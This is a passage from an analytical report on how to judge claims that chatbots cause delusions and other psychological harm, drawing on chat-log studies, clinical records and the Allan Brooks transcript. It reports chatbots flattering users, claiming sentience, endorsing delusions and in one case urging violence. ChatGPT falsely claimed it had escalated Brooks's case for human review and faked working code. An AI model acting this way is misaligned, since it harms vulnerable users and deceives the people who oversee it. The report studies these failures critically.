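Both totals fall in the "possible" range, but small judgements can move a case out of it. Ms A asked ChatGPT about an AI version of her brother that she was "supposed to find". If that belief was already a delusion, the illness began before the exposure, and the lower total drops from 2 to −1, or "doubtful". The question about other causes can also change a total by three points. *Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia* reports a score of 4 for an antibiotic suspected of causing psychosis,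 but the score would have been 7 if the doctors had ruled out the patient's other drugs.

The scale also favours well-documented causes. LiverTox recommends scoring each suspected cause separately and choosing the one with the highest total. Ms A's stimulant would get the same points as ChatGPT on nine questions and one more on the first, because psychosis is a recognised side effect of stimulants. The stimulant would score 3 to ChatGPT's 2, or 5 to its 4, only because doctors have had decades to write about stimulants. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review from June 2026, concludes that no reported case has yet established that a chatbot caused delusions, so for now every chatbot scores 0 on the first question.

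A chat log is the closest equivalent to a blood test for a drug because it records the exposure, but nobody knows how much flattery would be toxic. "Dose" could mean hours, messages or how strongly the chatbot agreed with the user. *From Pharmacological Trigger to Manic State*, a review of drug-induced mania, ranks re-exposure as the most informative kind of evidence, but doctors can't ethically give a recovering patient a flattering chatbot to see if the delusions come back. Improvement after exposure stops is easier to observe but much less informative, because mania can end on its own and doctors usually change the treatment at the same time.

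Even for drugs, raters using the Naranjo scale can disagree badly. Naranjo's own team reached a kappa of 0.64 to 0.71 on 63 cases, but two reviewers who applied the scale to 225 suspected liver injuries agreed on only 45% of them, with a kappa of 0.17. The total score therefore deserves little confidence, and the scale is useful for chatbots mainly because reviewers using it have to write down the other possible causes.

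### Who drives a delusional spiral

A user may say that the chatbot led them into a delusion, while the developer replies that the chatbot only followed the user's lead. Dohnány et al. (*Technological folie à deux*, 2026) proposed that both can be true, with the user and the chatbot strengthening each other's false beliefs. Mehta and colleagues tested this idea on the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

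Their statistical model predicts whether the next message will be delusional. For a user's message, it works like this:

log-odds = baseline + a × chatbot's influence + b × user's own influence

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and the weights a and b measure how strongly each influence counts. Each delusional message adds to the influence of whoever sent it, and the influence then fades:

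influence now = e^(−λ) × (influence one turn ago + new delusional messages)

The influence fades faster when λ is larger, halving every ln 2 ÷ λ turns. A turn is one message from the party whose behaviour the model predicts. A matching pair of equations predicts the chatbot's messages. The average estimates imply that, leaving aside any further messages it provokes, a single delusional message multiplies the odds of later ones as follows.

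| Direction of influence | Odds for the next message | Odds for the third message | Half-life in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | × 3.5 | × 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | × 1.7 | × 1.10 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | × 2.6 | × 1.7 | 2.52 |
| User on their own later messages | × 2.1 | × 1.5 | 2.40 |

Users therefore had a strong but very brief effect on the chatbot. Mehta and colleagues describe the chatbot's effect on users as longer-lasting. It did last longer than the users' effect, but the effect of one message still halved in less than a turn. The chatbot's effect could build up only because it sent so many delusional messages. The chatbot's accumulated influence on its own later messages was the largest, averaging nearly three times any other. Once a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to continue, and a developer could try to fix that failure regardless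 of who raised the idea first.

To test whether chatbots affected users at all, the researchers refitted the statistical model without that influence. This one-way model, in which only the user influences the chatbot, predicted the messages significantly less well (likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988, p < 0.001). But with about 390,000 messages, even a weak influence would produce a tiny p-value, so the multiplier of 1.7 is a better guide to the size of the chatbot's influence.

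Even if a chatbot's messages help predict what the user will say next, that doesn't prove the chatbot changed the user's mind. Language models are good at continuing a line of thought. If a user hints that the universe is sending them signals, the chatbot may spell out the delusion one message before the user would have done so anyway. Its message would then predict the user's next one without causing it. Rising mania or lack of sleep could also make the user's prompts stranger, and those prompts could draw stranger replies.

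Labelling errors could also make the chatbot seem to influence users more than it did. Most of the human raters agreed with the language model on only 67% of the user messages it labelled delusional. The model also used the three preceding messages as context for each label. That context is necessary for interpreting a reply such as "Exactly!", but a delusional message from the chatbot could have made the model more likely to mislabel the user's reply as delusional.

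An experiment could address the other explanations by randomly assigning some users to a chatbot that agreed with their delusions, but Mehta and colleagues rightly reject this as unethical. Their results make it harder to believe that the chatbots only echoed their users. But all 19 people had become delusional, so the study can't show how many of them would have stayed well with a better chatbot.

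### The argument from timing

If a change to a chatbot caused harm, more people should have fallen ill soon after it. In April 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with and flatter users. That month ChatGPT also became able to draw on earlier conversations. Morrin and colleagues found that most of the harms reported to the Human Line Project began in the second or third quarter of 2025.

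The match is suggestive, but only 86 of the 185 accounts included a month and year. OpenAI also withdrew the update within days, so the update can't by itself explain harm that began in August. The memory feature lasted longer, and GPT-4o may have remained too agreeable after the update was withdrawn. ChatGPT was also gaining users, which would have increased the number of cases even if the chatbot hadn't changed.

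Publicity is a serious rival explanation. The articles that Pierre and colleagues cite on chatbots and delusions appeared in *Rolling Stone* in May 2025, *The New York Times* in June and *The Wall Street Journal* in July, with more in both newspapers in August. The accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed date from 7 August onwards. People who had fallen ill in the previous few months would have remembered it most easily and had the most reason to write. The question on the second-hand form was only "When did this happen?", so some relatives may have given the month in which an article helped them make sense of the illness, rather than the month it began.

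The form stayed open until February 2026, so people could also have used it to report harm that began in late 2025. Relatively few accounts described such harm, which might mean that the danger had passed. But press attention may also have faded, and some people who became ill in December would still have been too ill to report it in February.

Bergson and colleagues used medical records instead of the reporting form, and found that 24 of the 28 cases (86%) came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The period after the release was about 57% of the time they searched, so an even spread would have put fewer cases there. But chatbot use was growing over those years, and doctors were probably becoming more likely to ask about it and record the answer.

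A stronger test would take the dates from chat logs, which publicity can't alter, and compare users of different chatbots. If GPT-4o was responsible, the rise should be much steeper among ChatGPT users than among users of other companies' chatbots, whereas news coverage and a new reporting form should affect both groups. The 86 dated accounts are too few for this comparison, because ChatGPT featured in about two-thirds of the full set, leaving few accounts about other chatbots.

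### Real symptoms with the wrong cause

A trial of statins, which lower cholesterol, shows how strongly people can believe in the wrong cause of their symptoms. For *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*, Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021) recruited 60 people who had stopped taking statins because of side effects that began within two weeks of starting them. Each person received 12 bottles to use in random order, one a month. Four contained statins, four contained identical placebo tablets and four were empty. Participants rated their symptoms from 0 to 100 every day, and 49 completed the year.

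| Month | Average symptom score | Months in which participants stopped the tablets early |
|---|---|---|
| No tablets | 8.0 | – |
| Placebo | 15.4 | 17.2% |
| Statin | 16.3 | 21.6% |

The researchers measured the nocebo effect by dividing the increase in symptoms on placebo, which only expectation could explain, by the increase on statins:

(15.4 − 8.0) ÷ (16.3 − 8.0) ≈ 0.9

About 90% of the extra symptoms in statin months therefore also appeared in placebo months. Howard and colleagues had planned to calculate a ratio for each person, but some people felt better on statins than on nothing, which made the individual ratios meaningless. They pooled the scores instead, which doesn't affect the averages in the table.

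The participants' symptoms were real, and they were right that taking the tablets made them feel worse, but they were mostly wrong about why. Stopping the tablets didn't reveal the cause either, because symptoms fell by more than half within three days on 50% of the occasions when participants stopped statins and 60% when they stopped the placebo. People who try this on their own also tend to stop when they feel worst, which is when they are likely to improve anyway. A user who quits a chatbot during a very bad week and then recovers may wrongly conclude that the chatbot caused the harm. Half of the 60 participants were taking statins again six months after the trial, many of them presumably reassured by their own results.

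People who believe that phones and Wi-Fi make them ill have taken part in similar tests. In *Does Short-Term Exposure to Mobile Phone Base Station Signals Increase Symptoms*, Eltiti, Wallace and colleagues (2007) first exposed 56 such people and 120 others to a signal openly. They then repeated the test with those who stayed in the study, without participants or experimenters knowing when the signal was on. *Electrohypersensitivity* (de Vocht and Röösli, 2025) discusses a review of 40 broadly similar experiments. Under blinded conditions, people who considered themselves sensitive could not detect the fields better than chance. They did report symptoms when they knew the field was on, and in some experiments when researchers falsely told them it was.

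These experiments can't rule out slow effects or prove that no sensitive person exists. Expectation is also only part of the likely explanation. De Vocht and Röösli think the most relevant explanation may be that people who are already unwell look for a cause and settle on electromagnetic fields. Someone who has felt low for months could settle on a chatbot in the same way after reading an alarming article. *Statin Therapy and Cardiovascular Prevention*, a recent review, warns doctors against using the nocebo effect to dismiss patients' concerns, and people who blame chatbots deserve the same consideration.

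### When the exposure is readable text

The comparison with tablets is weaker because a chatbot's words have to be read and understood before they can affect anyone. A statin can act on muscle whether or not the patient knows they have taken it, so a placebo can separate the drug's effects from those of belief. If a chatbot's reply persuades a man that his tablets are poison, the belief is the harm, and it would make no sense to subtract it as a nocebo effect. The term "nocebo" fits only symptoms that come from thinking chatbots are dangerous, such as anxiety after an ordinary conversation.

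Researchers can't use a blank text as a placebo, because users would notice, but they can hide which version of a chatbot people are using, as some randomised trials have done. Such trials can test whether agreeable replies do more harm than neutral ones, though participants may still guess which version they have.

A stranger can read a chat log and judge whether a reply encouraged someone to skip their medication, but radio waves contain no advice to check. Such a reply would be a specific and plausible way for the chatbot to have changed what the person did, though it wouldn't establish that the chatbot had done so.

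Expectation also explains some reports much better than others. It could easily account for a vague feeling of being worse off after using a chatbot, especially in someone who had just read about the dangers. It is a poor explanation for Ms A's first episode or for the case of the man who had taken mushrooms, because both people trusted ChatGPT and expected it to help them. The serious alternative explanations in their cases are drugs and lost sleep.

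## Reports compared with chat logs

A user may be able to prove what a chatbot told them even if they can't prove that it made them ill. In principle, it is easy to check the log for the words they reported. But logs can be incomplete, and many are too long for anyone to read in full. Users who share their logs may also differ from those who don't.

### Nineteen logs

Moore and colleagues made the most detailed attempt so far to compare users' reports with their chat logs. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they asked people who felt psychologically harmed by a chatbot to describe the experience and upload their logs. The Human Line Project passed on other logs after removing names. The 19 usable logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the logs recorded the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. One user supplied 31% of the messages, and another supplied only 125.

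The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 53 labels for what users and chatbots did, later cutting them to 28. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score from 0 to 10 how well each label fitted each message, given the three messages before it. Most labels required a score of at least 7, but those about self-harm and violence, and a few others, required at least 9. To check the results, the researchers had three people judge each of 20 messages per label, ten flagged by the model and ten chosen at random.

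The table gives some of the main rates, averaged across participants, so the heaviest user counts no more than the lightest. The last column gives the number of flagged messages in the check on which most raters agreed with the model.

| Behaviour | Average share of messages | Flags that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or the chat | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
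| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages had at least one sycophancy label. Restating what the user said counts as sycophancy, and a chatbot may do that in ordinary tasks such as helping with a tax return, so the figure is weaker evidence against the chatbots than it appears.

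The evidence that chatbots present themselves as sentient is much stronger. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise implied that it was sentient. One told its user, "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence."

Moore and colleagues report in the published version that 15 of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot. After a user did so, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. So a user who says "it told me it loved me" is describing something these chatbots often did. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic message, but this doesn't show that romance kept people talking, because users who were already attached may have both written and flirted more.

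### How far to trust the labels

The ten random messages per label make a sample of 280, which gives a rough idea of how much the model over-counted.

| | Raters applied the label | Raters did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flagged the message | 19 | 30 | 49 |
| Model did not flag it | 6 | 225 | 231 |
| Total | 25 | 255 | 280 |

The model's precision, the share of its flags that the raters accepted, was 19 ÷ 49, or 39%. It found 19 of the 25 messages that the raters labelled, or 76%. The two errors partly cancel out:

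corrected rate = flagged rate × precision ÷ share of true cases found

17.5% × 0.39 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 8.9%

The raw rate was therefore about twice the rate the raters found. The model agreed with them on 87% of the messages, but a model that never flagged anything would have agreed on 91%.

The errors varied so much between labels that it would be wrong to halve every figure in the study. Multiplying each rate by the share of flags that raters accepted would lower the rate for sentience only from 21% to about 20%, but the rate for grand significance from 37.5% to about 12%. These corrections are rough because there were so few messages per label.

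Some of the errors are also matters of opinion. The three raters were unanimous on only 13 of the 25 messages that most of them labelled. When the researchers looked again at some of the disagreements, they thought the model had probably been right about a few.

These errors matter much less for a single harm report, because a reviewer can read the reported message. They matter a lot for claims about how often chatbots behave badly, including Mehta and colleagues' findings on who drives a delusional spiral, which are based on similar labels.

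### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Two researchers read every user message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. They didn't search the rest of the logs by hand, so they would have missed a user who hinted at suicide in words the model didn't flag.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal messages | After violent messages |
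|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated it | 9.9% | 33.3% |

These figures are from the published version. A preprint gives the rate for encouraging violence as 17% in one passage and 33.3% elsewhere, and says in one place that all 19 users expressed romantic interest.

The 33.3% figure depends on one of the weakest labels. A majority of raters agreed with the model on only three of the ten messages it flagged as facilitating violence. If only 30% of its flags on replies to violent messages were also correct, the rate would be about 10%. The share of correct flags might be higher for those replies, since a reply to someone who has just threatened to kill people is more likely to concern real violence than a message picked from anywhere in the logs. The 30% estimate is also uncertain because it comes from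 only ten flagged messages, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%.

The label for discouraging violence did equally badly, with three of ten accepted. The chatbots may therefore have discouraged violence even less often than the table suggests. The researchers could largely settle this by reading the replies to those 82 messages, as they did the messages themselves.

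The percentages also come from very few people. Only two users sent five or more violent messages, and only three sent five or more suicidal ones. A chatbot's behaviour in one long conversation could therefore change the percentages a great deal, and they can't be read as the share of users whom a chatbot encouraged.

An individual reply can be judged without any of these rates. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and threatened to kill people who worked there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted to burn them, do it "as retribution incarnate". That reply is unacceptable by any reasonable standard. He appears to be the participant who died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The log is therefore important evidence, but it doesn't establish that the chatbot caused his death.

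### The missing comparisons

The study shows that chatbots said such things to people who reported harm. It can't show how often logs support harm reports, because the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. The paper mentions eight excluded logs, but it is unclear whether these were all the excluded logs or only those in languages other than English. If they were all the excluded logs, at least 19 of 27 logs (70%) contained signs of delusion. Otherwise, no minimum can be calculated.

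Even an exact figure would not measure how often logs confirm users' reports of harm. If someone reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to starve themselves, the log might confirm every word, but it would have been excluded if it contained no delusions. A log full of delusions might also lack the particular remark that its owner complained about.

The way the logs were selected also helped to produce one of the findings. The researchers looked for signs of delusion using a group of labels that includes four chatbot behaviours, one of which is claiming to be sentient. A log could therefore get into the study partly because the chatbot claimed to be sentient, which helps explain why nearly all the logs contain such claims. How often the claims occur within the logs is more informative.

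There was also no comparison group of users who came to no harm, so we can't tell whether praise in 65% of messages is unusual for GPT-4o. If equally heavy users who stayed well received just as much praise, it would still be sycophantic, but it would do little to explain why some people were harmed. Researchers could mix the two sets of logs and have raters label them without knowing which were which. Heavy users do donate logs for ordinary research, so researchers should be able to find such a group.

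Moore and colleagues call their cases "veridically harmful", meaning that the harm was real, but acknowledge that they mostly had no diagnoses or records of mental health outcomes. Journalists had confirmed some of the events, but the logs alone don't justify calling all 19 cases veridically harmful.

### Interviews with the same people

Moore and colleagues write that they interviewed many of the same participants and that "their accounts corroborate their chat logs". This would be valuable if it meant that someone had checked each interview claim against the logs.

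In the study they cite, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people, in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, to learn what delusional spirals were like for them. The study's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, lists two research questions, one about the experiences and one about how people made sense of them afterwards. Neither the poster nor the summary of the study reports an item-by-item comparison with the chat logs.

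Interviewees report themes similar to those in the chat logs. One person said that the chatbot was "planting seeds of grandiosity", and grand claims about users are common in the logs. Interviewees also said they came to believe that the chatbot was sentient, as the users in the logs did. These similarities make it unlikely that the interviewees invented their experiences, but a person could describe the general pattern correctly and still be wrong about who first suggested contacting a newspaper, or whether the chatbot ever told them to see a doctor.

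The agreement is also less independent than it sounds. Moore worked on both studies, and the interviewees came from an online community of people with similar experiences. Some may have reread their logs before the interview, and one had asked a chatbot to help analyse the spiral.

A proper comparison would take little work, since the researchers already have much of the material. In the survey they used to collect logs, they also asked people to describe what had happened. One researcher could list the checkable claims in each description, and a second, who had read only those claims, could mark each one as confirmed by the log, contradicted by it or absent from it. Even 19 such comparisons would give a first estimate of how accurately people report what a chatbot said.

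### Allan Brooks's transcript

The closest thing to such a check is *The New York Times*'s analysis of conversations between ChatGPT and Brooks, the recruiter who believed that the two of them had invented a new kind of mathematics. Brooks gave the newspaper a full export of his conversations. The analysis, republished by DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, covers three weeks in May 2025 in which Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. Reporters read hundreds of pages and used AI to search and summarise the rest.

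Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, also went through the transcript with Brooks's permission. His *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) quotes the complaint that Brooks sent to OpenAI's support team soon after the delusion ended. Brooks wrote it within weeks of the events, and most of it can be checked.

| Brooks's complaint | In the transcript | Outside the transcript |
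|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT insisted that the world's fate was in his hands | It did | – |
| It encouraged him to build science-fiction weaponry | It proposed a levitation machine, drew a force-field vest and linked to lab equipment on Amazon | Whether he built any of it |
| It urged him to alert the National Security Agency and others | It told him to warn people and drafted messages | The messages he sent, and the one reply he received |
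| The experience had a severe psychological impact | He wrote that it had made his mental health "2000x worse" | His health before, during and after |

The transcript strongly supports Brooks's account. It also shows that he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, which counters the objection that he should have been more sceptical. ChatGPT reassured him each time. When he asked on the first night whether he sounded delusional, it replied that he was "not even remotely crazy".

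An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted by Nolan (2025) in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*, said that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how it responds to people in distress. The quoted response did not dispute the transcript.

### A log can contain false statements

A reviewer can't take everything in a log at face value, as Brooks's attempt to complain shows. He told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about the conversation immediately, and it replied that it was going to "escalate this conversation internally right now". When Brooks doubted this and asked whether it was true, ChatGPT replied that his distress had automatically triggered a flag and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later, it told him that the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity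 incident".

ChatGPT had made all of this up. It could not send a conversation to OpenAI's staff for review or see whether the company's automatic systems had flagged anything. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew this, but Nolan reports that ChatGPT was so insistent that Adler began to wonder whether it had gained the ability. He asked OpenAI, which confirmed that it had not.

Suppose Brooks had believed ChatGPT's claim that it had reported his case to OpenAI, and had later repeated it to a journalist. The log would appear to support him because ChatGPT did say this, but his account would be false. The log is misleading in the same way about ChatGPT's claim to have cracked industry-standard encryption. ChatGPT first wrote real programs, and when they didn't work, it faked success.

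False promises like these could also hide harm from the company, because a user who thinks the chatbot has already reported a problem has little reason to write to anyone. Brooks did write to OpenAI's support team, and the first personal reply he got was about how to change the name ChatGPT called him. He objected that he was making a serious report of psychological harm, and received another generic message. According to DT Next, a support agent eventually acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards". None of this correspondence is in the chat log, so an investigator who had only the log would know that Brooks tried to complain, but not that he reached OpenAI or how it responded.

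### Life outside the conversation

Brooks's ChatGPT export also lacks the turning point in his story, which came when he described his discoveries to Google's chatbot, Gemini, and it told him that the chance of their being real was close to zero. Gemini probably responded differently from ChatGPT because Brooks gave it a fresh description, so it had no long story to continue. When reporters gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude fewer than 20 messages from the middle of the ChatGPT conversation, both responded much as ChatGPT had.

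Other facts missing from the transcript bear on whether he was ill. He was skipping meals, sleeping less and smoking more cannabis as the stress grew. The psychiatrist Nina Vasan read hundreds of pages and saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. Brooks's therapist didn't think he had been psychotic or clinically delusional. Vasan thought the cannabis was significant, while Brooks said he had used it for decades without psychological problems. They could disagree about all this even if they accepted the transcript as accurate.

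Brooks's text messages show that a friend also encouraged him, which someone reading only the ChatGPT log could easily miss. Brooks sent the friend, Louis, a screenshot and joked, "Give me my $1,000,000." Louis replied that Brooks might be onto something and was eventually drawn into the delusion himself.

### Incomplete exports and discarded replies

Brooks supplied all his conversations, but five of the 19 users in the Stanford study supplied only one. They may have picked the worst one, or the only one that mattered. Eight logs arrived as PDF or Word files without message times or the name of the model, so they can't show whether the conversation came before the illness or which version of a developer's rules applied. Anyone can also delete an awkward paragraph from a Word file without leaving an obvious trace, though there is no sign that these users did.

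Even a complete export needs interpretation, because ChatGPT stores a conversation as a tree. If a user edits an earlier message or asks for a new reply, the conversation splits, and the old version remains on its own branch. For each conversation, Moore and colleagues followed the branch marked as current in the export, or the longest branch if none was marked.

A chat log that shows only the current branch, without the replies the user discarded, can make a chatbot look better or worse than it was. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman to stop taking her tablets. She asks for another reply and gets one that tells her to call her doctor. She remembers the first reply, but a reviewer will see only the second and may conclude that she is mistaken. Or suppose a man rejects four sensible replies and keeps a fifth that supports his delusion. The chatbot then appears to have agreed with him at once.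 The reviewer needs the discarded replies to judge either case fairly.

Moore and colleagues also left out messages that the export marked as hidden, such as developer instructions and search results. Those messages could show, for example, that a strange answer came from a web page the chatbot had just read.

### Role-play

Many users write fiction with chatbots, and a log doesn't always show what they believed. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0% of sessions in donated Character.AI chats, and dark or risky role-play in 30.7%. Someone searching those logs for threats would find many in the chats of people who were in no danger.

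Excluding role-play can remove most of the evidence. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) began with 553 donated transcripts and kept 145 after excluding very short ones and role-play unconnected with the user's real identity. It kept 47 of 57 from the companion app Replika, but 98 of 496 from Character.AI. Excluding such role-play is sensible in a study of how companions treat vulnerable people, but it could miss users who began with fiction and came to treat it as real. One user in the Stanford study began by writing a screenplay, grew attached to a recurring character and fell in love with the chatbot after it wrote love letters in that role.

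When a conversation began as fiction, the user's own account is essential because only they can say when they started to believe it. Messages to friends or purchases made at the time may support that account. A developer can't dismiss a complaint just because the conversation began as fiction, but that doesn't entitle a user's lawyer to treat every line of a horror story as advice.

### Choosing the worst excerpts

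Lawyers and journalists naturally quote the worst replies in a log. Those replies are real, but they can make the chatbot's usual behaviour look worse than it was. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) give some idea of this effect in *DelusionEval*. They picked 589 excerpts from the Stanford logs because each contained a particular behaviour, then gave various models the users' messages and the preceding conversation and recorded the models' replies. The original replies showed the delusion-related behaviours 86.2% of the time. GPT-4o, which had written most of those replies, showed them only 50.3% of the time when it answered again.

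The researchers expected a large gap because they had chosen harmful conversations. Chatbot replies vary by chance, so someone who picks out bad replies and tries again will usually get better ones. But GPT-4o also saw at most 20 messages of context in the test, and the original conversations could be far longer. In another test, adding 350 earlier messages raised a model's rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. A company that replays a short excerpt and gets a safe reply therefore hasn't shown that the user was wrong.

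### Who donates logs

Most people don't share their chat logs. Of the 1,131 Character.AI users Zhang and colleagues surveyed, 237 (21%) donated chats. SPIRALS collects accounts of harmful experiences and makes the transcript optional, so people who wouldn't share one can still take part.

People who report harm may be more likely to donate their chat logs if the logs support their report. Suppose 100 users report harm and the logs would support 60 of them. If half of those 60 donate but only a fifth of the other 40 do, researchers will receive 30 logs that support the report and eight that don't. They will find that 79% of reports are supported, when the true figure is 60%.

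Shame could have the opposite effect. The most damaging conversations may include sexual messages, threats or secrets about other people, and users may prefer to keep them private even when the logs would prove them right. People who deleted their logs as part of their recovery can't donate them.

Researchers can correct for some of this if they survey everyone first, as Zhang and colleagues did. They can use the survey answers to estimate each person's chance of donating, then give more weight to donors who resemble the people who refused. If young men rarely donate, for example, each young man who does can stand in for several who don't. But this works only for differences the survey measures. If people refuse because of a humiliating conversation they never mention, donors of the same age and sex can't stand in for them.

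A study of harm reports should therefore ask everyone the same detailed questions before requesting logs, and publish how the people who refused to share them differed from those who agreed. A less intrusive option would also help, such as letting users search for the disputed conversation with a researcher present, without handing over the rest of their logs.

### What developers can see

OpenAI already holds its users' conversations, so it doesn't need to wait for users to donate them. It could check a complaint against its own copy and, with the right safeguards, look for similar replies to people who never complained. It has also shown that it can match survey answers to usage data. It can therefore estimate unreported misbehaviour much better than any outside researcher can.

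Chat logs are of little use if nobody acts on them. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had automated tools that could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks, but that they weren't connected to the rest of its safety system. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that was going through millions of ChatGPT messages and couldn't keep up with the disturbing ones.

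Developers also decide what to publish. An article from Santa Clara University quotes Adler's warning that AI companies will be "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". A correct figure can still mislead if the company leaves out less flattering ones. Moore and colleagues want companies to give independent researchers anonymised data on harmful events, including borderline cases, and to publish safety results whether or not they are favourable. The borderline cases would help supply the missing comparison group.

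Academics can't simply publish their logs either. *DelusionEval* describes reliably removing all the personal details from very long conversations as infeasible. Other scientists can apply for 725 short excerpts under Stanford University's *DelusionEval Controlled Data Use Agreement* (2026), which forbids linking the excerpts to any other information if that could help identify someone. This protects people who shared very painful conversations, but it rules out most attempts to compare an excerpt with its owner's interview, complaint or medical record.

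A reviewer faces fewer obstacles when working with one consenting user. The user can export the log, and the developer can confirm that it matches the company's copy, including the dates and discarded replies. Neither side would then have to trust the other's version, and the user's other conversations could stay private.

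## Reports compared with clinical records

A reviewer looking for a diagnosis needs the notes of someone who examined the user, because even a verified chat log doesn't contain one. Older notes are especially valuable because the people who wrote them didn't know what would happen later. If a psychiatrist wrote in 2021 that a man thought his neighbours were spying on him, that entry stays the same whatever he later remembers or a newspaper reports in 2025.

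### What the clinician saw and what the clinician heard

A clinician is trained to tell a delusion from an odd belief, and can record a danger that the patient doesn't see. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German hospital by Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), asked patients what they used chatbots for. A few mentioned counting calories or planning weight loss, and one of them wrote that they had bulimia. In a survey of the general public, such answers could be mistaken for benefits. The diagnosis makes them worrying, but it doesn't show that the chatbot was at fault, since it may have had no way of knowing about the illness.

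Records have gaps, too. The date on a note is the date of the appointment, not of the first symptoms. "No psychiatric history" can mean that the patient was always well or that they never asked for help.

The largest gap in clinical records concerns what the chatbot said. If a psychiatrist writes, "Relapsed after ChatGPT told him to stop his tablets," she saw the relapse, but unless she read the log, she only heard about the advice, usually from the patient or his family. Her note therefore adds a second witness to the relapse but not to the advice. Clinicians also copy text from one note to the next, so the same remark can appear five times without anyone having checked it. Her opinion about the cause is stronger evidence, because she knows what else can cause a relapse, but it still rests partly on what the patient told her. Few clinicians see the conversations. Live Science called Ms A's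 case unusual because her doctors had used detailed logs instead of relying only on her memory.

### The Danish records

The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues, Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen, searched psychiatric records for signs of chatbot harm. The records contained 10.7 million staff notes on the 53,974 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten alternative spellings of each, which they had generated with ChatGPT.

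The search found 181 notes, about one in 59,000, concerning 126 patients. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen read the notes independently and discussed disagreements until they agreed. They judged that the notes of 38 patients were compatible with harm from chatbot use, and sorted these patients by their main problem.

| Main problem | Patients |
|---|---|
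| Delusions | 11 |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 6 |
| Eating disorder | 5 |
| Seven other categories, including mania, depression and anxiety, with fewer than five patients each | 16 |

Apparent benefits were nearly as common as apparent harms. The notes described 32 patients using chatbots in ways that seemed good for their mental health, such as learning about their illness or easing loneliness, and 20 using them for practical tasks. These judgements have the same weakness as those about harm, because they depend on what patients told staff.

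"Compatible with harm" was also defined broadly. The two readers were told to count any use that potentially contributed to a patient's symptoms, and their examples included a patient with delusions about a chatbot and a patient who asked one about suicide methods. Neither example requires a bad reply, so the 38 could have included a patient who asked about suicide methods and received only a refusal and a helpline number. The figure is therefore a count of possible harm, whether or not the chatbot misbehaved. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from describing individual cases, so outsiders can't tell how many involved a bad reply.

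### Two percentages, neither of them a rate

The 38 patients are 0.07% of everyone in the study and 30% of those whose notes matched the search, so chatbots could be made to look almost harmless or very dangerous depending on which figure is quoted.

Neither figure is the rate of harm among chatbot users. The first includes patients who never used a chatbot, and some whose last appointment was in the autumn of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It also counts patients as unharmed if nobody asked them. The second covers only patients whose chatbot use somebody thought worth recording. A nurse is more likely to record that ChatGPT confirmed a patient's delusion than that it gave him a recipe. The true rate probably lies between the two figures, but that range is too wide to be useful.

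The German study gives some idea of how many users the Danish notes missed. Diel and colleagues asked every new patient whether they had consulted a chatbot about their mental health, and 30.1% of those who answered had. If the Danish share were the same, about 16,000 patients would have done so, and the notes would mention fewer than 1 in 100 of them. The Danish share was almost certainly lower, because the German clinic asked its patients later, between October 2025 and March 2026. Even at 3%, though, there would have been about 1,600 users, and the notes would mention roughly 8% of them.

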